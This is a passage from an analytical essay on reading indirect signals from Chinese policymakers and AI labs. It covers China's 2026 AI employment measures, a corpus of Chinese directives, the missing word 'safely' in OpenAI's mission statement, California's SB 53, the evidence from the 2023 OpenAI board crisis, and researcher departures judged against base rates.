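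Some of the correct forecasts were easy. In January the labour ministry had promised a document on AI and jobs, as Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reported, and state media had been recommending retraining for months. By June the government had told officials to track AI's effect on jobs, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority*. The measures still support Sheehan's main claim, because a ministry had promised the policy but the State Council's own office issued it, with instructions to every province and ministry.

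In one sentence of AI Plus, a string of nouns could mean either using AI to assess employment risks or assessing the risks that AI poses to employment. The Georgetown translators chose the first meaning, while Sheehan and Lawfare, an American legal publication, chose the second. The General Office's measures call for assessing the effect of AI applications on employment, which confirms the second meaning.

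Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) left out the two passages most likely to slow automation, the buffer period and the caution about labour-intensive industries. Anyone who read only this official English version would have got a milder impression of the guidelines. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), from a Chinese business news service, included the caution.

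Sheehan had also heard what he called a rumour that He Lifeng, a vice premier, was personally worried about AI and jobs and had commissioned a study. The published measures can't confirm this because they show what the government decided, but not who pushed for it or who objected.

### A database of clear and vague instructions

A single document cannot show whether its vagueness is unusual. In *CAPC-CG* (2026), Sun, Chang and colleagues introduced a corpus of 337,038 laws, regulations and ministerial rules, which Chinese central authorities issued between October 1949 and March 2023. It contains about 3.3 million paragraphs, and the researchers sorted instructions into five categories according to what they tell lower officials:

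- prohibiting ("no, you cannot")
- authorising ("yes, you can")
- pressuring ("yes, you must")
- flexible ("yes, do it flexibly")
- ambiguous ("you may or may not")

Three trained specialists annotated about 6,000 paragraphs by hand, labelling those without an instruction as neutral. Their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86 during training, as measured by kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.86 means they agreed about 93 per cent of the time.

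The researchers then trained a language model, GPT-4o-mini, on these examples and used it to label the rest. It separated positive instructions, prohibitions and neutral paragraphs with 91 per cent accuracy, then sorted the positive instructions into their four categories with 87.5 per cent accuracy. If errors in the two steps are independent, the model labels roughly 80 per cent of positive instructions correctly in both. In the second step, it did worst on ambiguous instructions, which it often confused with flexible ones.

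In the corpus, flexible instructions dominate the directives on digital transformation and on science and technology, so loose wording in an AI plan is normal and not a sign that leaders are hesitating. Sun and colleagues code only instructions to officials as directives, so the sentence in the 2026 employment measures encouraging companies to explore a buffer period would not, by itself, count as one.

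But the labels are very weak evidence of motives. The corpus is based on the theory that central leaders are deliberately vague so that local officials can adapt. Ministries that cannot agree, or officials who do not know what to do, may produce equally vague paragraphs, which would get the same label. The accuracy figures measure only how well the model reproduces the specialists' judgement, whereas George could check his colleagues' inferences against captured German records. The corpus also leaves out speeches and state media and ends before AI Plus, so it covers neither that plan nor the Politburo sessions.

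### How OpenAI's mission lost the word "safely"

American non-profits describe their mission every year in a public tax return, Form 990. In its return for 2023, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it described its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed in early 2026 that the word "safely" was missing, and some saw this as evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety.

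The two returns do differ, but OpenAI replaced the whole sentence rather than just deleting a word. The new sentence is almost the same as one in its charter of April 2018, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit laboratory, and the charter discusses safety at length in a separate passage. Whoever prepared the return may have copied the best-known version of the mission. In that case "safely" would have disappeared whatever the company thought about safety, so its absence is very weak evidence.

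A lawyer would have had a more specific reason to drop the phrase about financial return. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI had announced the restructuring publicly, so outsiders learned little new from the tax return.

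The wording of the mission still matters. To get approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A mission that mentions safety would give those directors a clearer instruction. The agreement is much better evidence than the tax return of what OpenAI must do, because officials can enforce it.

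### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives more company texts this kind of legal weight. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Before the law, a company could delete a promise without announcing it, and outsiders had to guess why.

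The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because a false claim now carries a legal risk, a company's claim that it ran a safety test is stronger evidence that it did. Omissions are also more informative, since the law lists subjects that every framework must cover.

Companies can respond by promising less. A lawyer who worries about penalties will prefer "we consider external review" to "an outside group tests every model" because a vague commitment is hard to break. A published justification may leave out the real reason for a change, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details. A $1 million fine is also small for a company of this size.

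Reports of serious incidents will help outsiders less than the frameworks do. Companies must report such incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names, so readers may learn that an incident happened but still have to work out which lab was responsible.

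## Staff departures, board changes and public appearances

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is the best test so far of Kremlinology on an AI lab, because many outsiders guessed at its causes and a lawsuit later made much of the evidence public. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in a blog post that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 750 employees threatened to quit. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had returned as chief executive and most of the directors who removed him had left the board.

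Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company for abandoning its non-profit mission. *Musk v. Altman* produced sworn depositions in 2025 and a trial in spring 2026. These are the closest AI equivalent to the captured German documents that George used, though lawyers chose which parts to show the court. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict did not settle why the board had acted.

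### Guesses about the firing

The most famous guess was that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, had seen a frightening breakthrough. "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam," Musk posted that month. Musk argued that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and so must have had a serious reason for the dismissal (quoted in Mollman, 2023). The question "What did Ilya see?" then went viral, and many people took it seriously, according to Manning's book chapter of the same name on Sutskever.

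In the court record, grievances against Altman date from well before late 2023, so a sudden discovery at that time cannot explain them. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and got one when several directors left. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati, the chief technology officer, had listed complaints about Altman's management as early as September 2022.

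Other outsiders suspected a dispute over safety. Within a day of the firing, *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) pointed to Sutskever's fears about superintelligence. The newsletter article *Speculation*, also from November 2023, suggested a clash over the direction of AI and cited Altman and Sutskever's body language in a June video as evidence. But colleagues may look uncomfortable on stage for many reasons, and the video was five months old.

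This guess was partly right. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a new model, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Her complaint was about Altman's honesty regarding a safety procedure, not about how dangerous the model was. She described her concerns as "completely management related".

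A third group suspected a plot. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, records posts that blamed Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors, or the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who replied that the news had surprised him. There had been secret planning. Sutskever talked with D'Angelo and two other independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and wrote them a 52-page memo, which he sent as a disappearing email and kept from Altman. D'Angelo was involved, but Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her, so the posters had blamed the wrong instigator.

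Sutskever also recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. By his account, the proposal came after the firing and the talks were extremely brief, which makes it less likely that the firing was a plot to bring about the merger.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a better guess by counting votes. On 22 November, Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Gwern's argument that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint directors who agreed with him. Sutskever's testimony confirms that the balance of the board mattered and that he and Altman had discussed removing Toner, but it doesn't show that this dispute triggered the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner denied there was any single trigger.

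### The board's statement, taken literally

Readers who believed the board's statement came closest to the reason for Altman's firing. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Toner testified about Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. The board gave no examples in its statement, but it did name its actual complaint. Many outsiders assumed that such a vague statement hid something more dramatic.

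An internal memo from the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was less reliable. He told staff that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything about OpenAI's safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Murati's evidence about the safety board contradicts at least part of his account.

In court, Altman disputed the directors' description of him, speaking of "misunderstandings" and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The record is therefore much better evidence of what the directors believed than of whether they were right.

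Calcalist reported that Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason to protect the company. That makes his damaging testimony more credible, and so does the fact that he wrote the memo long before the lawsuit. But most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. Even as a director, he had relied on second-hand evidence about the chief executive, and he said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

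### Public shows of loyalty

Many employees posted hearts to support Altman. Murati was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return, though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which side would win and didn't realize that her own choice would decide the outcome.

Sutskever signed the letter too. On 20 November, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his role. In court he explained that he had feared the company would be destroyed, but he did not say he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

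An outsider who sorted executives into factions by their signatures would have put both of them on Altman's side. The letter was weak evidence of support for Altman because people who distrusted him would also sign it to save the company or their shares. Sutskever, an insider, also misjudged the mood, as he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

In early 2024 Gwern gave a 90 per cent chance that Sutskever would leave or lose influence by the end of the year, and a 75 per cent chance that Murati would. Sutskever left in May and Murati in September. Executives who help to remove a chief executive seldom stay long after he returns, so Gwern could make the forecast without knowing what either of them privately thought.

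### The safety researchers who left in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI within hours of each other in May 2024. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike's first announcement said only "I resigned", and readers treated the lack of thanks as a message. Ettinger's *‘What did he see???’* reported speculation that the two men had seen something dangerous.

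A few days later, Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several people familiar with the team then told journalists that OpenAI had refused many of its requests for computing power, despite publicly promising it 20 per cent of what the company had secured. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". Readers had therefore been right to take the curt announcement as a sign of discontent, but the cause was a dispute over resources rather than a terrifying AI system.

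In a warm farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI and that he was leaving for a personally meaningful project. He gave much the same reason under oath in 2025, citing "a big new vision" that suited a new company. Two leaders of one team left on the same day and gave different reasons, but an outsider who saw only the exits would probably have assumed a single cause.

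Other departures were harder to interpret because of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise, and could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, risking about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and also dropped them that year.

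A former employee's silence had therefore meant very little. By April 2025, twelve former employees were willing to criticise OpenAI in a court filing (Fortune, 2025).

### Base rates and an invented example

People often leave AI labs for ordinary reasons. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated two-year staff retention in 2025 at 80 per cent for Anthropic, 78 per cent for Google DeepMind, 67 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Meta. At OpenAI's rate, a team of 20 would lose about two people every six months even if nothing was wrong.

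The superalignment team had about 20 members and lost at least five in the six months to May 2024. If people left independently of one another, a team of that size would lose five or more in about 4 per cent of six-month periods. However, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two of the five over alleged leaks, which leaves three, and a team of that size would lose three or more in about 29 per cent of periods. People also tend to follow colleagues out, and critics noticed this team because of its losses. The number of exits alone was therefore a much weaker warning than Leike's statement.

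The figures below are invented. An observer starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a lab has downgraded safety, and each row shows how one sign on its own changes that estimate.

| Sign | Probability if the lab has downgraded safety | Probability if it has not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained exits | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A public resignation statement blaming the lab | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
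| No such statement, though leavers are free to speak | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 15% |
| No such statement, and leavers have signed non-disparagement agreements | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.97 | Just under 20% |

The exits raise the odds by half, from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which is a probability of about 27 per cent. The statement raises the probability much more, because a lab that had kept its safety standards would rarely provoke one.

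The last row assumes that the agreements deter nine out of ten critics. Silence is mildly reassuring when departing staff can speak freely, but under the agreements it provides almost no evidence. If someone speaks out anyway, the ratio is still 10, because the agreements reduce criticism by the same proportion in both cases.

### Thinking Machines and the price of researchers

Murati founded her own lab, Thinking Machines, after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and a founding researcher, Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, and at least two more researchers left within days. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the exits had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the lab's product plans,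 but thought it had recently eased. Both claims come from this one anonymous source, who was in contact with the lab's staff.

The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit, and each had an obvious interest in its own version. Murati reportedly told her staff that her lab had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told OpenAI staff that, before the dismissal, he had said he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him.

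Kahn and Goldman also tried some Kremlinology. The three men would report to Simo, who ran products, and not to OpenAI's head of research, which might mean that the men wanted to build products. But the reporters added a second explanation that also fits the reporting line, that Simo had seized a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising.

The moves continued in summer 2026. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. Her explanation may be true, since a researcher's job is more focused than a founder's, but outsiders could not tell from it where she was going.

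Arrivals are just as hard to interpret. Joining Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety, doesn't necessarily show that a recruit shares its mission. A source told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that some recruits were coming for the money. Researchers also move for computing power, influence and the freedom to choose their own approach.

### Jokes about reading the labs

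Few people seem to have called any of this "Kremlinology" in dated public writing, seriously or as a joke, though the habit is common. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) compared it to pop fandom. In August, people searched an OpenAI employee's post about the company's coding tool for the release date of OpenAI's next model, some of them using numerology. A few realised they might be taking it too far.

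According to an undated joke on Backlist, employees of OpenAI or Anthropic who suddenly post a lot are "probably leaving their job". This could be true, but people remember a burst of posts when a resignation follows and forget the many employees who post heavily and stay.

During the 2023 crisis, Willison explained how conventions in news articles give clues to how journalists got their information. This method is closer to Rush's reading of Pravda than studying employees' posts is, because professional reporters follow fairly consistent rules when describing their sources.

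### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs

Observers still pay close attention to seating and attendance at political events in China. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and observers used state television footage to identify the guests. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD sat near the centre of the front row, facing Xi. None of the six entrepreneurs who spoke ran an internet platform. Many observers inferred that Xi preferred manufacturing and chips to online services, a preference his speeches had already made fairly clear.

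Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, also sat in the front row. He had largely disappeared from public life after criticising financial regulators in 2020, so his presence was more surprising and therefore more informative. It suggested that Beijing wanted to reassure private business. On 30 April, China passed a law to promote the private economy, which is consistent with this, but the government had published a draft the previous October, so the law was already planned before Ma's appearance.

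The presence of Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, was less informative. DeepSeek's R1 model had made him famous in January, and he had already attended a meeting with the premier that month. Almost any Chinese government would have invited him, whether it planned to support his company, supervise it more closely, or both.

Observers could not find Robin Li, the founder of the search and AI company Baidu, at the meeting, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by about 7 per cent that day. Investors seem to have read his absence much as Muscovites read Beria's absence from the Bolshoi. But Baidu was due to report its quarterly results the next day, which gave some investors another reason to sell. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, was not visible either. No public campaign against Baidu followed, and by September its shares had risen well above their price before the meeting.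 Investors who sold because of Li's absence and did not buy back missed the recovery.
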